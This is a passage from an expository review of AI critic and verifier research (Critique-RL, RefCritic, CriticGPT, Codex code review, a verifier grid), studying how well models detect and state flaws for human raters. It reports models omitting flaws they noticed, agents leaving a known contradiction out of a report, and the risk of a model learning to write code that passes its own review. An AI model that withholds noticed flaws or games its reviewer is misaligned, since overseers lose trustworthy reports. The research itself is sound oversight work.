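Critics are therefore limited by what they can state as well as by their strength. If a model detects a flaw through a statistical regularity it cannot express, making the critic larger than the policy may improve its detection without giving the rater anything to check. The researchers acknowledged that the gap could remain large even after much effort.

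### Rewarding verdicts and comments separately

The 2022 critics learned only by imitation, so their training did not directly reward them for stating the flaws they detected. Two later groups used reinforcement learning to train critics for mathematics. Both separated a critic's verdict on whether an answer is correct from its comment, which the policy uses to revise the answer. Neither measured the CD gap, but their results show how far the accuracy of the verdicts and the usefulness of the comments can diverge during training.

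Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, first rewarded the critic whenever the policy's revised answer was correct. The resulting critics were too cautious, so the policy kept more of its correct answers but fixed few of its wrong ones. They then tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for leaving a right answer right. These critics objected too readily, and the policy spoiled correct answers as well as fixing wrong ones. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

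Their solution trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic gets a reward only for a correct verdict. In the second, it gets a reward for correct revisions plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, and a penalty keeps it close to the first-stage critic. The table gives results on MATH, a set of competition problems, for a critic and a policy that both started from Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters.

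| Training of the critic | Correct verdicts | Correct answers after revision |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | 45.7% |
| Imitation only | 67.6% | 51.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, revisions rewarded | 71.4% | 53.9% |
| Reinforcement learning in two stages | 85.2% | 58.4% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, the 7B policy's accuracy averaged 9.0 points higher with the two-stage critic than with no critic and no second attempt. It was 7.3 points higher than with a critic trained by imitation, and 3.9 points higher than with the revision-rewarded critic in the table.

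Verdicts improved more than comments did. With a smaller, three-billion-parameter model, the first stage raised the share of correct verdicts on MATH from 66.5% to 78.7%, but the share of correct answers after revision rose only from 44.2% to 45.9%. The second stage raised that share to 48.6%.

Xi and colleagues also tested the comments separately from error detection by having an oracle identify the wrong answers, so the critic only had to explain how to fix them. The 7B policy then reached 63.1% on MATH with the two-stage critic and 55.7% with the imitation critic. At the start, 54.3% of its answers were wrong. If it left its correct answers alone, it fixed about 32% of the wrong ones with the two-stage critic and 18% with the imitation critic. The two-stage critic's comments were clearly better, but about two thirds of the wrong answers stayed wrong even though the critic was told which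 they were. This was no doubt partly because the policy could not always act on a good comment.

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a starker contrast between verdicts and comments in *RefCritic*. They had a larger model write critiques, discarded those with a wrong verdict or other defects, and trained Qwen2.5-14B to imitate the roughly 10,000 that remained. On AIME25, a 2025 American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, the share of correct verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. The reviewed model's accuracy after revision rose from 14.5% to 15.0%, compared with 14.4% without a critic. When the researchers read the critiques, they found correct verdicts based on flawed reasoning, and comments that located the error but gave only vague advice.

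They then trained the critic by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = R_j + \lambda R_r.$$

$R_j$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. $R_r$ is the share of the policy's eight revisions that are correct, and it counts only if the original answer was wrong and the critic judged it wrong. $\lambda$ was 0 for the first 600 steps, because sampling revisions takes a lot of compute, and 1 for the next 300.

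Rewarding verdicts alone raised accuracy after revision on AIME25 from 15.0% to 18.5%, and the second phase, which rewarded revisions, raised it to 21.2%. Some of the second increase came from more training, since a control critic rewarded only for verdicts during the extra steps reached 19.6%. The reward for revisions therefore added 1.6 points. AIME25 has only 30 problems, but the effect was similar on the 2024 edition (1.3 points) and on a larger set of olympiad problems (2.1 points).

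Rewarding the critic for its verdicts improved revisions, which is surprising because imitation had improved verdicts with little effect on revisions. Part of the explanation is that the policy revises only the answers the critic rejects, so better verdicts direct its second attempts to the answers that need them. Critiques also grew from about 500 tokens to about 3,500 by the end of training, and the longer checking may have given the critic more to pass on to the policy.

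A critic smaller than the model it reviews can also help a little through its verdicts, even if nobody reads its comments. Tang and colleagues used a 14B critic to review answers from QwQ, a 32B reasoning model from Alibaba. They discarded the answers the critic rejected and took a majority vote among the rest. With 32 answers per problem, accuracy was 1.5 points higher than with a plain majority vote and 1.1 points higher than when QwQ reviewed its own answers.

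Training therefore seems able to narrow the gap between the flaws a critic detects and those it usefully states, but neither group came close to closing it. Their evidence also comes from policies revising their answers rather than from human raters. A policy may fail to correct an error that a rater would have confirmed immediately, which makes the comments look worse than they are. A comment can also improve a revision by giving away the solution. Tang and colleagues filtered such critiques out of the imitation data, but rewarding correct revisions still encourages any comment that helps the policy, including ones a person could not check.

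### Unstated flaws in newer models

A brief search found no remeasurement of the CD gap on models from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. The closest result comes from *RPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models that recommend products or content notice a false premise in a user's request. Seven reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, produced 31,172 responses. In about 24,600 of these, the model identified the false premise in its reasoning, but 6,625 of those (26.9%) did not mention it in the final answer. This rate varied with the type of error, from 12% in one group to 73% in another.

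This kind of omission differs from what the CD gap measures. The models had stated the flaw in their reasoning but left it out of their answers, so a rater who could read the reasoning would have found it. They were also answering users, who had not asked for criticism. Groups of models can also leave out flaws they have noticed. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) describes a run in which a group of agents reviewed material with four known contradictions. A private probe during the task showed that the group had noticed one of them, but its final report did not mention it. This single run shows only that such omissions occur.

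Anyone repeating the 2022 measurement would have to decide whether the detector may also reason before its verdict. If it may, its reasoning will often contain a critique, and the CD gap will depend largely on how much of that critique the model passes on. If it may not, the measurement excludes the way these models detect most errors. The gap would also look small for a strong policy, however much the critic left unstated. If the policy is right 95% of the time on every question, even an oracle that picks the better of two answers gains less than 5 points of accuracy.

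### The generation-verification gap

Researchers have paid more attention to a quantity with a similar name. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied whether a model can improve by training on those of its own answers that it judges to be good. They defined the generation-verification gap between a generator $f$ and a verifier $g$ as

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

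$J(f)$ is the average quality of the generator's answers. $\hat{u}_g$ is the verifier's score for an answer, and $w$ turns the score into a weight, for instance by keeping only answers above a threshold. The gap is the improvement in average quality from this filtering. It generalizes the GD gap, in which the verifier picks the better of two answers. Some verifiers wrote reasons before scoring, but only the score affected the result.

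A strong generator leaves little room for improvement, so Song and colleagues also defined a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the distance to a perfect score. In the worked example, the detector raises accuracy from 40% to 55%, which is 15 of a possible 60 points, or a relative gap of a quarter. A detector that raised a better generator from 80% to 85% would have the same relative gap but a third of the absolute gap.

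The study tested models from several families on school and competition mathematics, sampling 128 answers to each question. The smallest models had a gap of zero or less under nearly every verification method, although they could solve some of the problems. When the verifier reasoned before giving a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pre-training compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend. When different models generated and verified the answers, the gap grew with the verifier's capability and shrank with the generator's, matching the opposite effects of critic and policy in the 2022 grid. When a model trained repeatedly on its own filtered answers, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds.

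These results are encouraging about detection, but they do not show whether critiques improve with it. In the worked example, the generation-verification gap is 15 points whatever the value of C. C would be 40% and the CD gap 15 points if the critiques were worthless, whereas C would be 55% and the CD gap zero if they conveyed everything the detector picked up. A larger generation-verification gap can therefore mean that a model's critiques give a rater more information, or only that they leave more out. Elasky and colleagues use the related term "generator-verifier gap" for a model's accuracy at judging answers minus its solve rate, and found that this gap did not predict when a critic would help a weaker judge.

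## Critics for model-written code at OpenAI, from CriticGPT to Codex review

In 2024, OpenAI researchers introduced CriticGPT, a critic that reviews code. Unlike the summarisation critics of 2022, it was trained with reinforcement learning. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, which newer ones have long surpassed, but *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* estimates how much larger an ordinary model would have to be to match a critic trained for the job. This estimate gives some idea of how much smaller than the policy such a critic could be.

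CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a network's weights. ChatGPT also wrote the code under review, so the critic and the model it reviewed had about the same underlying ability, though the code may have come from several versions of ChatGPT. After the checkpoint, CriticGPT received less training than ChatGPT, but its reinforcement learning was all on writing critiques.

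### Bugs with a known answer

Raters comparing two critiques of ordinary code may not know which is better. They can miss a bug that both critiques overlook or believe an obscure false claim, and many programs have no serious bug to find. The researchers therefore paid contractors to plant bugs in ChatGPT's code. In the paper's example, a user asks for a Python function that makes a list of n lists. ChatGPT's version creates n separate lists, and the contractor changes it to repeat a single list n times. The output looks the same at first, but editing one list now changes all of them.

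The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also checked that an existing critic, at first ChatGPT and later an early CriticGPT, missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

The same contractor then ranked three model-written critiques alongside their own description of the bug, and scored each from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any severe problem, whether it contained an invented bug or a nitpick, and how good it was overall. Contractors agreed more about whether a critique had caught a known bug than about the other points. The researchers trained a reward model on the overall rankings and trained the critic against it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm). Critics trained without planted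 bugs did much worse, although this finding comes from automated tests in which GPT-4 replaced the contractors.

The researchers tested their critics on two sets of programs, one with planted bugs and one with natural bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find. The natural bugs are more realistic, but a rater had already caught every one, so they cannot be used to test whether a critic catches errors that raters miss.

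CriticGPT and ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, typically spent about 50 minutes on a program, and could run the code and consult manuals. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs. The models' lead is more impressive because each bug had to be one that a model had missed at least once. CriticGPT was therefore a better reviewer than the typical rater, even though it was only about as strong as the policy.

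### More real bugs, more invented ones

A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs, but it also produces more false or trivial complaints. ChatGPT wrote a program that was supposed to open files only if they were in a folder called "/safedir". The program checked only that the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have opened a file in "/safedir2". CriticGPT caught this security hole, but it also criticized the program for opening files only for reading, which was all the program needed to do, and exaggerated the danger of printing error messages.

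To control this trade-off, the researchers added a search that runs each time the critic reviews a program. A critique consists of quotations from the program, each followed by a comment. The search forces the critic to start a quotation, samples four continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. In each of three further rounds, it forces another quotation and samples four continuations of each critique it has kept. The first round produces four critiques and the others eight each, or 28 in all. The search then picks the critique with the highest value of

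$$r + \lambda h,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of quotations, and $\lambda$ is a bonus for each quotation. Suppose that one critique scores 2.0 with two quotations and another scores 1.4 with four. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the shorter critique wins by 2.2 to 1.8. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the longer one wins by 3.4 to 3.0.

Developers can thus make the critic more or less thorough without retraining it. The researchers tried four settings, which gave between two and five quotations on average, and used the setting that gave four for most of their results. They did not know which setting would produce the best ratings for training a policy. Finding out would have required collecting a separate set of ratings at each setting and training on it, which they considered too expensive.

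Human reviewers further improved the trade-off between completeness and accuracy. In one condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added new ones. The resulting critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and much more complete than those contractors wrote alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than the contractors' unaided critiques. No search setting matched this combination, so contractors helped mainly by removing bad comments.

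### Both versions of the 63% figure are right

OpenAI has described its headline result in two ways. According to the paper's abstract, contractors preferred model-written critiques of natural bugs to human critiques in 63% of cases. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases. The paper's detailed results show that both are correct.

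| Comparison on natural bugs | First critique preferred | 69% confidence interval | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against contractors | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% | 91 |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% | 90 |
| Contractors with CriticGPT against contractors alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% | 73 |

The last column converts each preference rate with the Elo formula. CriticGPT leads ChatGPT and the contractors by the same amount, so ChatGPT's critiques were probably about as popular as the contractors' own. On natural bugs, then, all of CriticGPT's advantage over people seems to come from its training as a critic. On planted bugs, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

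The bottom row is the source of OpenAI's claim that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The 60% measures how often another contractor preferred the critique written with CriticGPT's help, not how often raters reached the right verdict. It also is not evidence that contractors preferred the edited critiques to CriticGPT's own, even though editing removed invented bugs.

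### Training in place of size

The researchers also used the planted bugs to compare critics with different amounts of pre-training compute. Extrapolating from models without critic training, they estimated that such a model would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT. Compute grows roughly with parameters times training data, so if a developer increases both in proportion, 30 times the compute means about 5.5 times as many parameters.

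A specialised critic could therefore be several times smaller than the policy and still catch as many planted bugs as the policy would when reviewing the code itself. This assumes that critic training helps by the same factor at every model size, which is doubtful for small models because a critic can hardly learn to describe a bug that it cannot detect. When the researchers trained classifiers to tell whether a contractor had tampered with a program, the small ones struggled, though performance improved smoothly with size.

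These classifiers were also a poor guide to what the critics could find. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a classifier does not bring out all of a model's knowledge, and left the critique-discrimination gap for later work.

ChatGPT wrote the code and contractors planted the bugs for critics of every size, so the smaller critics were reviewing code from a policy larger than themselves. The experiment therefore resembles a column of the 2022 grid, in which the critic grows while the policy stays the same. But because people planted the bugs, a stronger policy would not necessarily have made them subtler. The 30-fold estimate indicates how far training can replace size in a critic, but it can't be used to work out how fast a critic must grow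 as the policy's own errors become harder to find.

The estimate probably also overstates the benefit for natural bugs. CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs and learned to leave out types of error that were rare among them. Without the search, its critiques of natural bugs could be less complete than those of ordinary ChatGPT, partly because ChatGPT had received more training overall. CriticGPT without the search caught more natural bugs and made fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. Specialisation therefore helped on natural bugs too, but the researchers did not estimate how much compute that benefit was equivalent to.

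### From better critiques to better ratings

OpenAI also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these were not code, so the critic had little relevant training. Whenever it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

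The comparison overstates the critique's effect. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were presumably worse than average. If it had flagged a quarter of all the answers, the downgraded ones would be 6% of the total, the same share that raters downgraded without help. Some contractors may also have accepted false complaints, since nobody knew for certain which answers were flawed. Even so, a developer who can recheck only some answers would find about four times as many to downgrade by starting with those the critic flags.

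One experiment did measure whether critiques lead raters to correct verdicts. The researchers took difficult problems like those in programming competitions and sampled ChatGPT many times on each to get one program that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the program that worked, without running either. Critiques from an early critic of GPT-4's size, without the search, did not significantly help them. Model-written critiques had also hardly improved labelers' choices between two answers in the 2022 study.

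The researchers suspected that the policy had used much more computation than the critic. ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce a correct program, whereas the critic wrote one critique of each program. A critic with the same size and pre-training as the policy can therefore still be weaker if the policy gets more attempts. The researchers did not test whether giving the critic more computation would solve the problem.

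OpenAI's researchers also did not test whether a policy trained on critic-assisted ratings writes better code. They called this the ideal evaluation but found it too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data. The assumption could fail if critics make consistent errors, such as regularly inventing the same kind of bug, because the reward model would learn those errors. OpenAI acknowledged that contractors sometimes made mistakes after reading about an invented bug, but still announced that it was beginning to integrate similar critics into its RLHF labelling.

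The results also do not cover large programs. Answers in the training data averaged 300 to 400 tokens, and the researchers did not study bugs spread across many parts of a program, which are harder to point out in a single comment.

### Codex reviews code that Codex wrote

By late 2025, OpenAI was using a critic daily on whole codebases. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe this critic, the code reviewer in the company's coding agent, Codex, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They say CriticGPT shaped their methods but was unsuitable for deployment. The new reviewer can reason before commenting, use tools and inspect files other than the changed one. It uses the same underlying model that writes Codex's code, so the critic and the policy are again equal in general ability.

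The reviewer comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let it miss more bugs so that more of its comments would be correct, because they expected developers to ignore a noisy reviewer. They want each comment to have a high value of

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}},$$

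where $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the cost that a correct comment avoids, $C_{\text{verification}}$ the cost of checking it, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ the damage done by a wrong one. A comment is worth making only if this value is positive, which requires

$$P(\text{correct}) > \frac{C_{\text{verification}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}.$$

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. A bug that would waste two hours is worth mentioning if the reviewer is more than 21% sure of it. For a bug that would waste 20 minutes, the reviewer must be more than 75% sure. A spelling mistake that would waste two minutes is not worth mentioning even if the reviewer is certain.

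When OpenAI trains a model to write code, automated checks should catch as many errors as possible. False alarms matter less than in deployed review because no developer has to deal with them. The checks can also use information about the task that a deployed reviewer would have to guess. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single verifier for both training and deployment could fail at both, so they train the reviewer as a separate task. Since OpenAI wants the deployed reviewer to withhold doubtful complaints, the reviewer's comments probably include fewer flaws than the model could find.

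Reviews improved greatly when the critic had access to the whole repository, meaning all of a project's files. Most earlier reviewers had seen only the diff, a list of the lines that a change adds or removes, sometimes with a little surrounding code. With just the diff, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When the researchers let it read the repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further. A critic can therefore become stronger relative to the model it reviews without being larger, if it gets better information and tools for checking the code.

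For part of this evaluation, experienced engineers judged comments on recent changes to open-source projects. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reports that they found fewer incorrect or unimportant comments from GPT-5-Codex, the version trained for review. But Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explains that even experienced engineers find it hard to judge such comments on code they don't maintain. Trębacz had more than once dismissed a comment from Codex, only to discover after an hour's work that it was right.

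### Does Codex catch its own mistakes?

According to OpenAI, which sells the product, its code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day by October 2025, as well as reviewing OpenAI's own. OpenAI also reports that over 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive, and that authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of comments.

Codex commented on 36% of the pull requests it had generated entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of pull request and see no sign so far that oversight is weakening, though they acknowledge that the two kinds may differ. The lower rate could mean that Codex reviews its own code less accurately, or that developers put less effort into code they did not write.

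Neither percentage includes the bugs that Codex misses. If Codex misses an error in review for the same reason it made the error, it writes no comment, and the share of comments that developers act on stays the same. The rate could therefore stay at 46% while Codex overlooks more and more of its own mistakes.

Another experiment comes closer to measuring missed bugs. Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5.1-Codex different amounts of computation and counted how many known bugs in OpenAI's code it found. The reviewer found a large share of the severe bugs even with a small fraction of the tokens Codex had used to write the code. More computation mainly reduced false alarms. The researchers suggest that the reviewer needs fewer tokens because writing a correct change often requires a broad search, whereas showing that a change is wrong may take only a few well-chosen checks.

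However, the known bugs came from an earlier review model's comments, which people had confirmed. The test leaves out any bug that the earlier model missed, so it probably makes checking look easier than it is. This may also help explain why the result is so much better than in the 2024 competition experiment, where the critic had to deal with whatever errors ChatGPT had made on difficult problems. That critic also could not run the code.

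The same test gives some reason to worry about a model reviewing itself. At every budget, Codex found a smaller share of the known bugs in Codex-written code than in human-written code, and its performance on Codex-written code fell faster as the budget shrank. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that one kind of code may be harder to check than the other. Codex may also miss the same kinds of bugs when reviewing as it does when writing, and their experiment cannot separate these explanations. Testing a reviewer from a different model family on the same code might separate them.

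Because one model does both jobs, Trębacz and colleagues expect its abilities as writer and reviewer to improve together. But they see a risk that the model will learn to write code that gets past its own reviews, and they have no direct way to measure this. Developers may make the problem worse by treating a review without comments as proof that the code is safe, which Trębacz says is already starting to happen. OpenAI recommends using Codex as an additional reviewer, not as a replacement for people. The most relevant evidence would be how often code needs repair after it has passed review, since some of those repairs would fix bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues report that such repairs have become less common, but give no figures.

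## Fifteen verifiers checking fifteen generators

OpenAI could not count the bugs that Codex missed in its own code because nobody had a complete list of them. Researchers can count every miss when the problems have known answers. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2025 with 15 models, each of which checked answers from all 15, including its own. Like the 2022 grid for summaries, their results show how a checker of fixed ability performs as the policy improves, but they don't depend on labelers to decide what counts as a flaw.

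The paper calls the policies "generators" and the models that check their answers "verifiers". A verifier receives a problem and one answer, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". Only the verdict counts, and no rater sees the reasoning, so the grid measures whether a model detects errors, not whether its comments would help a person detect them.

### Separating strong policies from hard problems

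Fourteen of the models are open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The fifteenth is OpenAI's GPT-4o. All are far behind the models of 2026. The problems come from 12 benchmarks. Of these problems, 2,347 are in mathematics, from school arithmetic to olympiads; 1,196 are university-level exam questions, which mainly test knowledge; and 901 test reasoning in ordinary language, such as whether a conclusion follows from a short passage.

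Zhou and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty as the average solve rate across the models, based on 64 attempts by each,

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{G \in \mathcal{G}} \hat{p}_G(x),$$

where $\hat{p}_G(x)$ is the solve rate of generator $G$ on problem $x$. High values therefore mean easy problems. At 0.9, nine attempts in ten succeed.

The verifiers checked eight of each model's 64 answers to a problem, four right and four wrong if there were enough of each. A random sample of a strong model's answers would have contained few errors for them to catch.

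Balanced samples are not enough for comparing policies, because strong policies err mostly on hard problems while weak ones err everywhere. Verifiers might miss more of a strong policy's errors only because the problems are harder. To compare rejection rates, the researchers kept only the problems that every policy got wrong at least once. For each problem, they randomly drew one wrong answer from each policy, and they averaged the results over eight draws. They compared acceptance rates in the same way, using right answers.

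### Hard problems cost right answers

Verifiers accepted a larger share of right answers as problems became easier, in all three subject areas and across model families. The share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend.

One likely reason is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare results. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags match again if Bob picks either of the two balls, out of six, in the colour Alice moved, so the probability is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smallest models, got this right. GPT-4o checked the answer, came up with 1/5, and rejected the correct answer.

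On multiple-choice questions, this habit can make a verifier less accurate than random guessing. Suppose there are three options, and the verifier always picks a wrong one and rejects any answer that differs from its own. It then rejects every right answer. Wrong answers are split between two options, so it rejects only about half of them, and its balanced accuracy is about 25%. With ten options it would be about 44%, because the verifier's wrong answer would seldom match the generator's. On the hardest reasoning problems, some of which have only three options, the real verifiers scored below 50%.

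### Strong policies make errors that pass

The policy's strength affected how often verifiers caught wrong answers much more than how often they accepted right ones. Verifiers mostly accepted more than 70% of right answers from every policy, and nearly 100% from the strongest. But they rejected a much smaller share of wrong answers as the policy got stronger. In mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B has fewer than half as many parameters as the verifier, but it is newer and solves problems better. On a band of hard problems, it solves about 60% and the verifier about 40%.

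The table uses these two rejection rates to work out how many errors get through when each policy writes 1,000 answers. The solve rates are invented, and so are the acceptance rates for right answers, which are 90% for the weak policy and 95% for the strong one.

| | Weak policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 400 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 600 | 200 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 408 | 34 |
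| Wrong answers accepted | 192 | 166 |
| Right answers accepted | 360 | 760 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 65% | 82% |
| Improvement on the solve rate | 25 points | 2 points |

The strong policy makes a third as many errors, but almost as many get past the verifier. If it solved fewer than 77% of the problems, more would get past than with the weak policy. (The example applies the measured rejection rates to all problems, although Zhou and colleagues measured them only on problems that every policy sometimes gets wrong.)

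Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the last row verifier gain. For a policy with solve rate $p$, it is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{p\,\text{TPR}}{p\,\text{TPR} + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}} - p,$$

where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts. Like Song and colleagues' generation-verification gap, it measures the improvement from filtering, in this case by sampling answers until the verifier accepts one, with no limit on attempts. Lu and colleagues tried this with up to ten attempts for 144 pairs of models, and the formula predicted the actual improvements well.

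The example looks even worse when the verifier's verdicts are used as rewards for training. If accepted answers get a reward of 1 and rejected answers get 0, Youden's $J$ is the average reward for right answers minus the average reward for wrong ones. It is 0.58 for the weak policy but only 0.12 for the strong one. The strong policy's reward still favors right answers on average, but other features that affect the verdict, such as a confident tone, could easily outweigh correctness.

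Zhou and colleagues saw the same thing when they used GPT-4o to filter answers to fairly easy mathematics problems. Filtering cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. GPT-4o could catch more of the smaller model's errors than of the larger model's.

### One verifier, two wrong answers

Two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. What is the probability that the sum is even? The sum is even if both pick 2 (1 case out of 36) or both pick an odd prime (25 cases), so the probability is 26/36, or 13/18.

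Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, including the odd sum that results when one person picks 2 and the other picks an odd prime. It then added the probabilities of all three cases and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B flagged the contradiction, calculated a probability of 13/18, and rejected the answer.

GPT-4o overlooked the case in which both people pick 2. The rest of its solution was consistent with that mistake, and it arrived at 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B went through the steps, repeated the claim that both numbers have to be odd, and accepted the answer. It had shown that it could solve the problem when it checked the other answer, but it didn't solve it independently when the solution it was checking read well.

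According to Zhou and colleagues, this is the general pattern. Weak policies contradict themselves, which a verifier can notice without knowing the answer, whereas strong policies make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and reason coherently from there. To catch that mistake, the verifier has to question a step that is consistent with the rest of the solution. The researchers also had a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, elementary mistakes and missing final answers, and they report that the results support their explanation. But GPT-4.1-mini may have overlooked some contradictions in fluent answers, as the verifiers did.

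When told to solve each problem first, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B still rejected a smaller share of the errors as policies got stronger.

A critic that behaved like this verifier would be worse for a rater than no critic, because the verifier endorsed the faulty step in its explanation. But a verifier can approve an answer, while a critic usually has to name a flaw. OpenAI's code critics, for example, often found planted bugs that a classifier had missed. A critic required to object to the second solution might have found the missing case, and a rater could have confirmed it in seconds. The 17% rejection rate is therefore a reason to be cautious about critics, but they could still point out a larger share of flaws.

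### When solving ability predicts checking ability

Averaged over all problems, better solvers were better verifiers. The relation was close to linear only for problems of medium difficulty, where the correlation between a verifier's solve rate and its balanced accuracy exceeded 0.9 in every subject area.

On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%. Qwen3-32B solves about 60% of one band of hard problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both were about 70% accurate at checking answers to them. Zhou and colleagues think that even the best of their models did not understand these problems well enough for a higher solve rate to improve their checking. If so, the plateau is specific to these models, and a model that solved nearly all of the hard problems might well exceed it.

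Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solve almost all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracy at checking answers to these problems differs by about 10 points. Checking requires spotting the occasional subtle error in an otherwise good answer, a skill that solving the problem does not test.

### Where GPT-4o was little better than a 7B model

Zhou and colleagues then compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as filters for the answers of three policies. GPT-4o had little advantage on the easiest and hardest problems, and little on answers from the strongest policy, Qwen2.5-72B. Both verifiers rejected fewer than half of that policy's wrong answers to the reasoning problems, and the 7B model rejected more of them than GPT-4o did.

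The two verifiers performed equally in these cases because neither helped much, so the tie doesn't show that a small verifier is good enough. Filtering with either one raised accuracy by at most 10 points on the easiest and hardest problems, and by at most about 10 points on answers from the strong policy, Qwen2.5-72B. The easy problems left few errors to correct, while the strong policy did make errors but both verifiers missed many of them. GPT-4o's lead was largest on medium-difficulty problems answered by the weaker policies, where filtering also helped most.

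The researchers go further and conclude that making verifiers more capable does not overcome the basic difficulties of verification. Their comparison covers too narrow a range to support this. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, GPT-4o had a solve rate of 95.2%, compared with 93.8% for Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. As a verifier, GPT-4o was therefore not far stronger than the policy. The experiment shows that a modest improvement in the verifier does not help much against a policy of similar strength, but not how large an improvement would be needed.

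GPT-4o wrote fewer tokens when checking answers than when solving problems itself, averaging 193 per check and 482 per solution. When it filtered Qwen3-4B's answers to the same 181 problems, the retained answers were right 95.4% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o's own.

### Verifiers that reason at length

Most of the models in the grid reason only briefly. Zhou and colleagues replicated two of their three findings with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, where they reason at length before giving a verdict. These verifiers also accepted more right answers on easier problems and rejected fewer of the errors made by stronger generators, though the published heat maps suggest that the generator's strength mattered less than it did for ordinary verifiers. Unlike ordinary verifiers, they also caught more errors as problems became easier.

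The researchers did not test the third finding, on how solving ability predicts checking ability, with reasoning models. The models under review were still the original 15, so this test does not cover a reasoning model's errors. Such a model may check and revise its work before it answers, and any errors left would be ones it missed, which are probably harder to catch.

### Errors that verifier and policy share

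The rejection rate of 17% comes from one Qwen model checking another. Policy strength cannot be the whole story if two models with similar training also tend to make the same mistakes. How much this matters depends on how far their errors overlap beyond chance, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure with

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

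Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what that probability would be if their errors were independent, given their accuracies. A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree.

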